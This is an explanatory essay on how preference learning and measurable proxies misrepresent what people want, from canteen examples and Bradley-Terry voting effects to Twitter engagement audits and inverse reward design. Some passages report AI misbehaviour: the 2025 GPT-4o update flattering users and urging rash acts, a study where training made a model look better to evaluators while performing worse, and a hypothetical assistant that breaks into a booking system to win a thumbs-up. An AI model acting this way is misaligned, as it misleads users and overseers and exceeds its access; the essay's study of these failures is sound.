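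A developer may not know which of these the judges are doing. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when judges grade decisions and the algorithm treats the grades as rewards. The number learned for each step then measures how far it falls short of the best available step. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, note that maximising this number still gives an equivalent best policy. But the grades can become outdated when the environment changes. For example, a left turn gets a good grade because the destination is on the left, and that grade no longer applies if the destination moves. One of the main reasons for wanting a reward function was that it would carry over to new environments.

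### Pooling people who disagree

Most sets of comparisons come from many people, so the fitted scores have to combine their views. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out how the scores do this. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity, mood or instructions. The office worker's own labels have a hidden context if some were made at lunchtime and some in the evening.

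One of their numerical examples fits a canteen with 100 diners, each of whom always picks the dessert they value more.

| Diners | Cake | Fruit | Yoghurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

Cake beats fruit by 60 votes to 40 and beats yoghurt by the same margin, while fruit beats yoghurt by 90 to 10. Every majority agrees with the averages. But fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these votes, with yoghurt set at 0, gives cake a score of 1.03 and fruit 1.17, so an assistant that orders one dessert for everyone would order fruit.

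Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labels and every pair compared equally often, the fitted scores rank items by their Borda count, which is an item's average share of the vote against the other items. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place in each voter's ranking. Cake's average share is (60 + 60)/2 = 60 per cent, and fruit's is (40 + 90)/2 = 65 per cent. Fruit leads because it beats yoghurt by a wider margin than cake does. If the canteen stopped serving yoghurt, cake would come first, even though nobody's opinion of cake or fruit had changed.

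The rule also rewards dishonesty. If the 60 cake lovers claim to prefer yoghurt to fruit, fruit gets only 30 votes against yoghurt, its average share falls to 35 per cent, and cake wins.

In a more serious example, a chatbot advises American school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal award for students from low-income families. Training on their labels makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but very harmful to the students who need the money.

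In general, no algorithm can recover the average value of an item from comparisons alone. Suppose all diners value cake at 0, while half value fruit at 3 and half value it at −1, so the average value of fruit is 1. If the two fruit values are 1 and −3 instead, the average is −1. The vote between cake and fruit is evenly split in both cases, because a label records which item someone prefers but not how strongly. The averages can be recovered only in special cases, for example when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every item.

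The table doesn't show that fruit is the wrong answer for the canteen, because its average assumes that one diner's 10 and another diner's 3 are on a common scale. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem leaves each person's unit arbitrary. If the utilities of the 40 diners who don't care for cake are multiplied by ten, they will make all the same choices, but fruit will have a higher average than cake. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Their result shows that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to pooled labels amounts to applying a particular voting rule, which few developers have deliberately chosen.

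The number of labels each group supplies also matters. Lin and Brown derive a share of the labels above which one group's ranking becomes the fitted ranking. With three items, a group that supplies more than two thirds of the labels always determines the result. They also show that if every judge prefers every safe course of behaviour to every unsafe one, scores fitted to the pooled labels preserve that ranking. In their tests, when one group supplied ten times as many labels as the others, the scores favoured that group's goal but still ranked safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour.

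Siththaranjan and colleagues found a practical effect of hidden context in a public dataset from Anthropic. Half of the labels record which of two answers is more helpful and half record which is less harmful, but a reward model trained on all of them has no information about which question each judge was answering. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4 per cent of the prompts, compared with 25.1 per cent for a model trained on both kinds of label and 3.7 per cent for one trained only on the harmlessness labels. The harmlessness-only model, however, was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers.

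Their remedy is to learn a range of possible scores for each answer, which is wide when the labels conflict. Ranking answers by the bottom of that range cut the figure from 25.1 to 13.4 per cent in the best version, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Ranking them by the average score didn't help, and in that version raised the figure to 32.1 per cent. The improvement therefore came from choosing to be cautious when judges disagree. This caution is sensible for dangerous requests, but in the canteen it would mean ordering the food that the fewest people object to.

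### Differences that judges overlook

Judges who agree completely about what matters can still produce a wrong ranking if they notice some differences more easily than others. Xing describes this with the formula

log odds = η + β·Δ.

Here Δ is the true difference in value, the one the judge would find after considering everything relevant. β ≥ 0 is the attention the judge gives to this comparison. η is a default, a push towards one item because of its position, format or familiarity. The motivation for the formula is rational inattention, an economic theory in which people put only as much effort into a decision as seems worthwhile.

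Like the patient who couldn't tell two treatments apart, labellers can split evenly between two answers that differ greatly in value. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the two answers similar scores. This is worrying because a fluent answer with a buried error can produce such a split, and developers want the labels to catch those errors.

In Xing's example, items A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults, but attention varies from pair to pair. The figures below use one choice of scale.

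| Comparison | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Votes for the better item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A with C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B with C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

The majority is right every time. But no set of scores can match these votes. The first two rows put B and C at the same distance below A, so B and C should have equal scores, while the last row puts B two points above C. The algorithm has to compromise. When log odds are small, its compromise roughly matches each item's total. With C at 0, this gives

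2·r(A) − r(B) = 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8,

2·r(B) − r(A) = 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6,

and the solution is r(A) = 1.07 and r(B) = 1.33. Minimising the loss exactly gives 0.98 and 1.11. Either way, the fitted ranking puts B above A, although A is the best item and won both of its comparisons.

Something like this could happen with three summaries of a medical report. A and C are long and look alike, but C gives the wrong dose halfway down, and most judges who compare the two miss it. B is shorter and states the right dose in its first line, so a judge who reads B next to C checks the dose and catches the error. B beats C by a wide margin and A beats C narrowly, so the algorithm rates B above A.

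These votes are almost the same as those of the 100 diners, which were 60, 60 and 90 per cent. But the diners want different things, while the readers of the summaries would all agree if they read carefully. Helping the readers read would resolve their disagreement, whereas somebody has to decide how to weigh one diner's wishes against another's. A developer can't tell from the votes which of these situations they are in.

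### Why more labels do not help

A larger sample measures the log odds more precisely, but Xing's formula splits them into three unknown parts, and the labels only ever reveal the total. One can propose any true values at all, choose any levels of attention, and set each default to whatever is left over:

η = observed log odds − β × (proposed difference).

The result fits every vote. A bigger neural network or a different statistical method has the same problem if it learns from the same labels.

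For the office worker, the observed log odds of choosing cake are 0.85. Suppose β is 1 and the canteen keeps the cake at eye level, which alone adds 1.5 to the log odds. Then the true difference is

0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65,

and the worker prefers fruit. The manager could measure the effect by moving the cake to a shelf where it gets no such advantage. If it really is 1.5, the share of cake days should fall from 70 to 34 per cent. Subtracting it still assumes that the sight of the cake misleads the worker.

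Even when there is no default and the level of attention is known, inattention increases the number of labels needed to decide which of two items is better. Xing calculates that keeping the risk of error to 5 per cent takes at least 3.24/(β·δ)² labels, where β is the level of attention and δ is the size of the true difference. That is 324 labels when β·δ is 0.1 and 32,400 when it is 0.01. Halving the attention roughly quadruples the number. If judges ignore the relevant difference entirely, no number of labels is enough.

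Developers often save money by asking people to compare the pairs on which a model is least certain, where it predicts an even split of votes. This works if the split comes from random error around a small difference in utility, but if it comes from inattention, the developers are paying for random answers.

### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

One consequence of uneven attention does show up in the labels. If every item has a single score, the log odds around any loop of comparisons must sum to zero. In the three-item example, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0 instead of zero. Xing looked for such loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better answer.

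The original data had 57,477 contests between 64 models. Xing removed ties and rarely compared pairs, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The cyclic part, which no set of scores can reproduce, made up 4.2 per cent of the squared log odds. Random sampling alone would produce a share of about 2.5 per cent on average, and would produce 4.2 per cent or more less than 1 per cent of the time.

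A single score per model therefore doesn't fit these votes exactly, but it is a good approximation. The votes only weakly support the attention theory. Xing accepts that pooling different visitors and questions could produce the same cycles, as it did in the canteen. The estimated excess was largest for programming questions, where judging an answer takes effort, but that result was not statistically significant on its own. There was no excess for mathematics, where judging can take just as much effort. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides also weakened the overall finding.

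Votes without cycles can also be biased. If every judge adds half a point for a long answer, whichever answer it is compared with, the log odds still add up exactly, and the fitted score is the true value plus a bonus for length. The test for cycles, which can detect uneven attention, therefore can't detect a bias that every judge applies consistently.

### Timing, richer models and better questions

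Response times provide extra information, and a website can record them without asking the judge anything more. Most proposals for using them rely on the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a judge's leaning is a point that moves randomly between two boundaries, one for each option, while drifting towards the boundary of the option with higher utility. The judge chooses an option when the point reaches its boundary. A greater difference in utility makes the drift stronger and the decision faster. If one ignores the times, the predicted choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

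*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this model to estimate simple, linear utility functions from both choices and response times. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks, with a loss designed to keep small errors in the timing model from distorting the scores. *ResponseRank* (2025) also treats faster answers as a sign of stronger preferences. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) applies the idea to judges with different utilities. In the example where half the diners value fruit at 3 and half at −1, the votes are evenly split, but those who like fruit should answer faster than those who dislike it.

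Xing finds some support for this in an older experiment, in which 25 people made 31,854 comparisons between tilted bars. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was greatest. Their choices carried almost no information about the size of the difference. However, the experiment tested eyesight, each question had a right answer, and everything relevant was on the screen. A response time can reflect only the difference that a judge noticed. Someone who misses a buried error may pick the wrong answer quickly and confidently, and a worker who grabs the cake on sight would appear to have a strong preference for it. Comparing speeds between people also requires some way of telling whether a person has a strong preference or just tends to answer quickly.

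Richer preference models replace the formula instead of adding data. Some drop the single score and predict the result of each comparison directly, so they can handle cycles. Xing replies that such a model learns what judges choose, which may still differ from what they would choose if they noticed everything. The regret model and the range of scores have the same limitation. Each corrects one assumption about the judges, so using them well requires knowing which correction a particular set of labels needs.

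Another approach is to ask better questions. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person who teaches a robot to carry a mug of coffee and pays attention to a laptop but not to how close the mug comes to people. The robot's software detects from the demonstrations which features the person neglected. It discards what it inferred about those features, asks the person to choose between movements that differ in them, and tells the person what to focus on. In simulations without the added explanations, the method beat a standard one by an average of 13 per cent after five questions.

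In a study with 12 people, the better-chosen questions and the explanations each improved the inferred rewards. The participants had learned the robot's objectives beforehand, so the researchers could check the answers. The method assumes that someone who hears "focus on the distance to the person" ignores everything else when answering. This assumption makes each answer easy to interpret, but it gives no information about how to trade that distance off against the other goals. One participant was unsure "how much to prioritize" the named feature over the rest. In simulations where the person had neglected only one feature, the explanations helped at first, but the results got worse with more questions.

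Directing attention can also change the answer. If an assistant asks the office worker to compare cake and fruit, the worker will presumably choose fruit when told to focus on health and cake when told to focus on taste. The researchers had a list of what mattered for the mug, but there is no such list for dessert, so an assistant that chooses which features to mention comes close to choosing the answer.

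### Who does the comparing in 2026

In July 2026, Xing described human comparisons as a primary interface for teaching preferences to AI systems. Developers also use them to rank finished models, as on Chatbot Arena. But the judge can now be an AI system instead of a person, and in August 2026 Assmus and colleagues described the labels as coming from either.

The best-known replacement for human judges is constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. People write a list of principles, and a language model picks which of two answers fits them better. The original version used the model's choices for harmlessness and human comparisons for helpfulness. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) covers both kinds of feedback in a single chapter. In mathematics and programming, automatic checks can often replace both human and model judges. Companies seldom publish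 how many of a model's training labels came from people, so outsiders can't tell how far human judges have been replaced.

Using an AI judge changes the source of the labels, but the Bradley-Terry formula and its assumptions can stay the same. A model isn't subject to fatigue after a thousand comparisons and can process a long document in full each time, which should help with stability and attention. But individual biases partly cancel out across a crowd, whereas a single model biased toward long answers will carry that bias into every label.

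Written principles make the intended standard easier to inspect, because anyone can read them and object, but someone still has to choose them. A judge following a principle that puts health first would rank fruit above cake for all 100 diners, including the 60 who love cake.

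## Using a measurable proxy in place of utility

A canteen manager can avoid modelling anyone's mind by counting sales. If cake outsells fruit, the manager concludes that cake is better and orders more of it. Sales then serve as a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the place of utility. Clicks, viewing time, star ratings and money spent often play the same role. Anyone who relies on a proxy m assumes that it rises and falls with utility u, so that for any two options x and y,

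m(x) > m(y) exactly when u(x) > u(y).

Using a proxy still assumes a relation between people's behaviour and their utilities, although it looks simpler than the earlier assumptions because there is no β to choose and no bias to estimate. For the office worker who took cake on seven days out of ten, counting sales gives the same answer as Boltzmann rationality, which also treats the most frequent choice as the preferred one. If the manager counted evening remarks instead, fruit would be treated as the preferred food. The lunch record alone can't establish which food the worker prefers, so the answer depends on what the manager counts, and the manager can make that choice without noticing.

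Companies rely on proxies because they need a number for every item. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, around 42 million people use Twitter (now X) each day and write about 400 million posts, but each person reads only a few hundred. A ranking program can use the probability that someone will click on a post to pick the next one, but it can't do so from an instruction to keep people entertained.

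### Two ways for a proxy to fail

Some proxies are weakly related to utility from the start. If cake outsells fruit only because the fruit runs out by noon, sales are a bad guide to utility. The manager could discover this by stocking more fruit or by asking the diners.

Other proxies follow utility until somebody tries to maximise them. Suppose that sales do reflect what diners enjoy, and the manager starts paying the cook a bonus for each dessert sold. The cook moves the desserts next to the till and halves the portions so that people buy two. Sales rise without diners enjoying the food more. The manager could not have predicted this from last year's records, because the cook wasn't paid per dessert then. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for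 Alignment*, gives a hypothetical example with chatbots. People rate answers slightly higher when they contain a few emojis, so a chatbot trained to maximise ratings puts emojis in everything.

Some American hospitals have used a proxy that was wrong from the start. Many hospitals there use software to pick out patients for extra care, and one widely used program ranked patients by the predicted cost of their treatment. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined this program using the records of about 50,000 patients at one hospital. The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. At the score that triggered automatic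 referral, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of referred patients from 18 to 47 per cent.

The program already predicted cost accurately, so better predictions of cost would not have helped. Obermeyer and colleagues found the error because they also had a count of illnesses, which they trusted more than cost. An illness count is also a proxy for need, though surely a closer one. When they worked with the program's manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost, the disparity fell by 84 per cent.

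### What happens to whatever the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also do harm through what it omits, even if it is right about everything it includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this mathematically. In its model, the world has L attributes, and a person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy that covers only J < L of the attributes, and the robot maximizes it.

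If the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could get a higher score by reducing it a little and using the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy.

Their example is a social media feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents people's limited attention. The designers can measure revenue easily and quality with some effort, so they put these two in the proxy. The table follows one such feed that starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, where no attribute can fall below zero.

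| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

From the first row to the second, the proxy and utility rise together. An analyst with data from this period would find that the proxy works very well and would probably recommend raising it further. From the second row to the third, the proxy gains another 4.1 points, but diversity and well-being lose a combined ten points, and the feed ends up worse than it started.

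The loss in this example is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. First, for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the proxy must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, the robot eventually brings the person's utility to or below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy covers and whatever route the robot takes. If the condition on the set of states fails, some proxy and some route avoid this outcome.

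Diminishing returns are a common reason the condition holds. The thousandth unit of revenue adds little to anyone's life but may use as many resources as the first. The theorem describes where the process ends, not how long it takes, so a weak optimiser might never get past the middle row of the table. The result also depends on the attributes competing for resources, and sometimes they hardly compete. For example, a canteen can buy riper fruit without making the fruit less healthy.

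One remedy is to forbid the robot to change anything the proxy omits. If the proxy assigns the right value to the attributes it includes, every gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility. But the robot would need a way to identify the omitted attributes, and the designers used a proxy because they couldn't list or measure everything.

The other remedy is to keep revising the proxy. At each step, the person includes the attributes for which a unit of resources currently adds the most utility. At the start of the table these are revenue and quality. In the middle row a unit adds the same utility for all four attributes, so the person should stop the robot there. This works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. Without any such limits, the person can guarantee against a loss only by switching the robot off at once. The person must also be able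 to judge which attributes currently matter most, so the method replaces one large normative assumption with a series of smaller ones.

### Engagement on Twitter and X

Social media companies mostly rank posts by predicted engagement. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a post, sharing it and spending at least two minutes on it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this ranking gives people posts they say they want.

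In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. For each person, the extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown them, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each post, including whether they wanted to see posts like it when they used Twitter.

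Overall, people rated the posts chosen for engagement only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent posts, measured by the spread of ratings for the recent posts. For political posts, they preferred the recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the site. The ranking therefore raised the proxy, but by users' own ratings it barely improved the selection of posts overall and made the political selection worse.

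Posts chosen for engagement also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political posts. They contained more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies and left readers feeling worse about their opponents.

Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's twenty or so posts by whether the person said they wanted to see more like them. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing posts by the other side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by people's answers can therefore improve on ranking by engagement in some ways while narrowing what people read.

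The experiment covers one moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. A feed built from twenty posts is also weak evidence about one built from millions, which might include civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. The audit can't show whether engagement was a poor guide from the start or became one as people learned to write posts that attract it. If angry posts get more replies, people have a reason to write them, and this would affect the chronological feed too.

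*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that part of the problem is how different kinds of engagement are weighted. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, asked each person about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security, and used a language model to identify the values that posts expressed. People followed accounts whose posts roughly matched their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. X's ranking favoured posts that matched less well, and the correlation between people's own values and those it tended to promote was −0.15.

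Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, but replies did not, perhaps because people often reply to disagree. For Democrats, the correlation was 0.25 for likes and −0.07 for replies. For Republicans, it was 0.22 and 0.06. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded engagement, but the code that Twitter published in 2023 weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If every other kind of engagement counted the same as a like, replies would make up about two thirds of the total weight. Replying to disagree with a post could therefore bring someone more posts like it.

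Epstein and colleagues present this loop as a possible explanation that still needs a causal test. Their data on personal engagement are limited to 961 events from 149 people. The overall mismatch was also much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive. Still, the difference between likes and replies shows why "engagement" is too broad to name a proxy. Somebody has to decide how many likes a reply is worth, and that decision can matter more than the accuracy of the predictions.

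### User ratings and the flattering GPT-4o

In 2025, OpenAI found that ratings can fail as a proxy, as clicks can, although ratings seem safer because people give them to say whether something was good. On 25 April, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model not only flattered people but also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

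The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, said this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But adding it weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

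ChatGPT's thumbs-up rating seems to have worked as a proxy for helpfulness until OpenAI gave it more influence over training. Among the answers ChatGPT was already giving, a thumbs-up was probably decent evidence that an answer was helpful. Training then favoured whatever got a thumbs-up, and an answer can get one by praising the user without helping them. A person whose rash plan gets an enthusiastic reply may press the button at once and discover the problem a month later, when they can no longer record it as feedback.

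OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but the company went ahead because users reacted well in A/B tests, which compare how different groups of people respond to two versions of a product. These tests had much the same weakness as the training, because they also relied on how users felt about the answers at the time. The testers' unease was better evidence but harder to quantify.

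OpenAI's account gives a cause but no figures for it. Tasks where researchers know the right answer provide more direct evidence. Dragan described one such study, by researchers at Berkeley, Anthropic and elsewhere, in which training on human feedback made a model look better to its evaluators while its actual performance got worse. Dragan also imagined an assistant that has to book a table at a full restaurant. It breaks into the booking system and replaces another customer's name with its user's, and the user, who sees only the reservation, gives it a thumbs-up.

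After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is still a proxy, but flattery should be less likely to raise it, because people have time to see how the advice turned out. However, the company has to wait longer for each piece of evidence and will find it harder to tell which answer was responsible for the result.

### Trusting one signal to interpret the others

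A designer can treat clicks or ratings as evidence about a hidden quantity instead of maximising them. Milli, Belli and Hardt do this for Twitter notifications in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020). They suppose that a user either values a notification or doesn't, and use everything the user did with it to estimate the probability that the user values it. Since nobody observes value directly, the method relies on an anchor, one kind of behaviour whose relation to value the designer decides in advance.

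A canteen shows how this works. Suppose that the manager adds a button marked "less of this" and assumes that nobody presses it for a dessert they value. The manager also assumes that diners value half of the desserts they get. Diners finish 60 per cent of all desserts, but only 30 per cent of the ones for which they press the button. If the people who press it are typical of people who don't value their dessert, then diners finish 30 per cent of the desserts they don't value. To reach 60 per cent overall, they must finish 90 per cent of the ones they do value. The probability that a diner values a finished dessert is therefore

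(0.5 × 0.9) / 0.6 = 0.75.

The figure for the value of finishing a dessert came from the button, the two assumptions about the button, and the overall share of valued desserts. The manager never asked anyone about that value.

On Twitter, the anchor was a button marked "See less often". Milli, Belli and Hardt assumed that users never press it for a notification they value. The method also requires that the button carry information about value whatever else the user has done, and that no other behaviour depend on pressing it. Once a user has pressed it, knowing whether they opened the notification first must not change the probability that they valued the notification.

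Their first attempts went wrong because people often open a notification to see what it is before they press "See less often". Similarly, diners might taste a dessert before complaining about it. Suppose they taste 80 per cent of all desserts but 95 per cent of those they complain about. The calculation above would then put the probability that they value a dessert they have tasted at 41 per cent, below the starting point of 50, as if tasting were a sign of dislike. To correct this, the researchers added a link to the model so that opening or clicking on a notification could make pressing the button more likely.

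| What the user did | Estimated chance of value without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watched the video | 25% | 77% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |
| Liked the post | 67% | 95% |
| Stayed for more than 20 seconds | 30% | 99% |

The researchers preferred the version with the link because its results matched their expectations, such as that a like is stronger evidence of value than a click. This is a reasonable check, but it means they selected the model partly by their own views about value. They had no independent record of which notifications people valued. They deliberately didn't report whether the method increased engagement, because they would have been judging a measure of value by the proxy it was meant to replace. Instead, they suggested comparing the measure with surveys and watching whether people complain or leave the platform.

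The findings of Epstein and colleagues give some reason to doubt the high figure for replies. The two studies measure different things, since someone may be glad to see a post that offends their values. But the anchor can also miss a problem, because a person who argues with every infuriating post and never presses "See less often" will appear to value all of them.

The choice of anchor is the normative assumption in this method because it determines what "value" means. Suppose that the canteen manager trusts morning orders instead of the button and assumes that nobody values a dessert they turned down at nine o'clock. If diners finish 90 per cent of those desserts when they get them at lunch, they must finish only 30 per cent of the desserts they do value. The probability that a diner values a finished dessert then drops from 75 to 25 per cent. Diners behave as before and still finish 60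 per cent of desserts overall, so the drop comes entirely from the manager's choice of which behaviour to treat as evidence of value.

Evidence can rule out some bad anchors. For example, a "like" on Twitter is an unreliable positive anchor because, as Milli, Belli and Hardt note, people also use it to bookmark a post or end a conversation. Interviews can reveal such habits, but we can't use them to choose between the button and the morning orders.

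The method makes its normative assumption small enough to inspect. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) describes the method as assuming rationality for one strong signal, whereas Boltzmann rationality assumes it for every signal. That one signal, the anchor, must also stay reliable once the platform starts to maximise the estimated value. If the new feed hides the button or wears people down until they stop pressing it, the estimates will rise even though the feed hasn't improved.

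### Treating a written reward as evidence

Programmers who write a reward function by hand are also supplying a proxy, in this case for what they want a machine to do. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the machine should treat the written function as evidence about the programmer's true one. They assume that a programmer tends to write a reward function that leads to good behaviour in the situations the programmer had in mind. In symbols,

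P(r̃ | r*) ∝ exp(β · V(r̃, r*)).

Here r̃ is the written reward function and r* is the true one. V(r̃, r*) is the expected true reward when a machine follows r̃ in the training environment, and β measures how good the programmer is at writing reward functions. This is the same Boltzmann formula as before, with reward functions as the options instead of desserts. The machine uses Bayes' rule to combine it with a prior over the candidates for r*.

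In the main example in "Inverse Reward Design", Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function and tests it on maps that have only dirt, grass and targets, where it works well. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never thought about. If it takes her function literally, it may drive through the lava.

The formula makes the robot less sure about Alice's true reward for lava. The training maps had no lava, so the value of any behaviour on them is the same whether that reward is −100 or +100. The reward function she wrote is therefore equally likely in both cases and provides no evidence about lava. The robot continues to treat both values, and every value in between, as possible.

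Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the path that has the best worst-case reward across the candidate reward functions. Averaging the candidates would discard the uncertainty, because planning for the average is the same as planning for one reward function. In simulations on test maps with 5 per cent lava, this worst-case approach made the robot much better at avoiding lava. It also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava, which one of them identified as the target. The robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

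Avoiding lava was harder when the reward depended on software that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The software sometimes labelled lava as a target, and then even the cautious robot had trouble. The method also needs at least one candidate reward function that is close to the true one. All the programmers in these tests were simulated.

Caution can also make a robot miss good outcomes. A robot that avoids everything its programmer didn't foresee will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava, and a canteen assistant that planned this way would never put a new dessert on the menu. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask the programmer about such cases. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), develops this idea by asking the programmer to choose between reward functions. It still assumes that the choice leads to roughly the right behaviour in training.

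Because of that assumption, the method protects much less against a proxy that was already wrong in the situations the programmer tested than against situations the programmer didn't foresee. The hospital program ranked real patients by cost, and people who saw the rankings went on using them. Under inverse reward design, this would count as evidence that the rankings were about right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their formula treats a programmer's errors as random and leaves out systematic ones.

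Even a perfect inference from a reward function would recover only what the person who wrote it wanted. If the canteen manager writes a reward function that counts sales, an assistant might correctly infer that the manager wants a profitable canteen without complaints or food poisoning, but this would still leave open whether the office worker wants cake.

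## People's own verdicts on their mistakes

Most evenings, the office worker says which lunches were mistakes. In 2017, Armstrong proposed using such judgements to decide which behaviour counts as an error. His essay *Normative assumptions* starts with felt regret, a person's feeling or statement that they chose wrongly. Felt regret is unrelated to performance regret.

Regret is a natural place to look for people's verdicts on their own mistakes. Someone who says "I shouldn't have done that" claims to want something and to have acted against it. People also agree about many cases of irrationality, and almost everyone regards anchoring on a random number as a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone can't support such judgements, so Armstrong looked for the assumptions that people add to it.

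### A sword or a phone

In his example, someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or a phone. Afterwards they say either "I'm happy with my gift" or "I'm unhappy with my gift". This person always says they are happy with the sword and unhappy with the phone. Four numbers, any of which may be negative, describe what they might want:

- α is the extra reward from getting the sword instead of the phone.
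- β is the extra reward from saying "happy" instead of "unhappy", whatever the gift.
- γ is a further reward for saying "happy" after getting the sword.
- δ is a further reward for saying "happy" after getting the phone.

At this stage, the two sentences are only sounds that the person may like or dislike making. The person can't choose the gift, only what to say about it. After the sword, saying "happy" earns β + γ more than saying "unhappy". After the phone, it earns β + δ more. A fully rational planner therefore produces the observed behaviour if β + γ ≥ 0 and β + δ ≤ 0, or in one line,

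γ ≥ −β ≥ δ.

A fully anti-rational planner, which always does the worse thing, produces the same behaviour if

γ ≤ −β ≤ δ.

Since α appears in neither condition, the person may love the sword or hate it. The normative assumption that expressions of regret are accurate adds the condition α ≥ 0. The table gives one example of each combination, with β set to 0.

| Planner | α | γ | δ | What the person is like | Allowed if regret is accurate? |
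|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 1 | −1 | Wants the sword and says so | Yes |
| Rational | −1 | 1 | −1 | Wants the phone and lies about it | No |
| Anti-rational | 1 | −1 | 1 | Wants the sword, tries to lie and fails | Yes |
| Anti-rational | −1 | −1 | 1 | Wants the phone, tries to be honest and fails | No |

The last row reverses both the planner and the reward function of the first. The assumption about regret separates these two rows, which neither more behaviour nor a preference for simple explanations could do. It does not rule out the third row, in which a person wants the sword, wants to hide this and bungles the lie every time.

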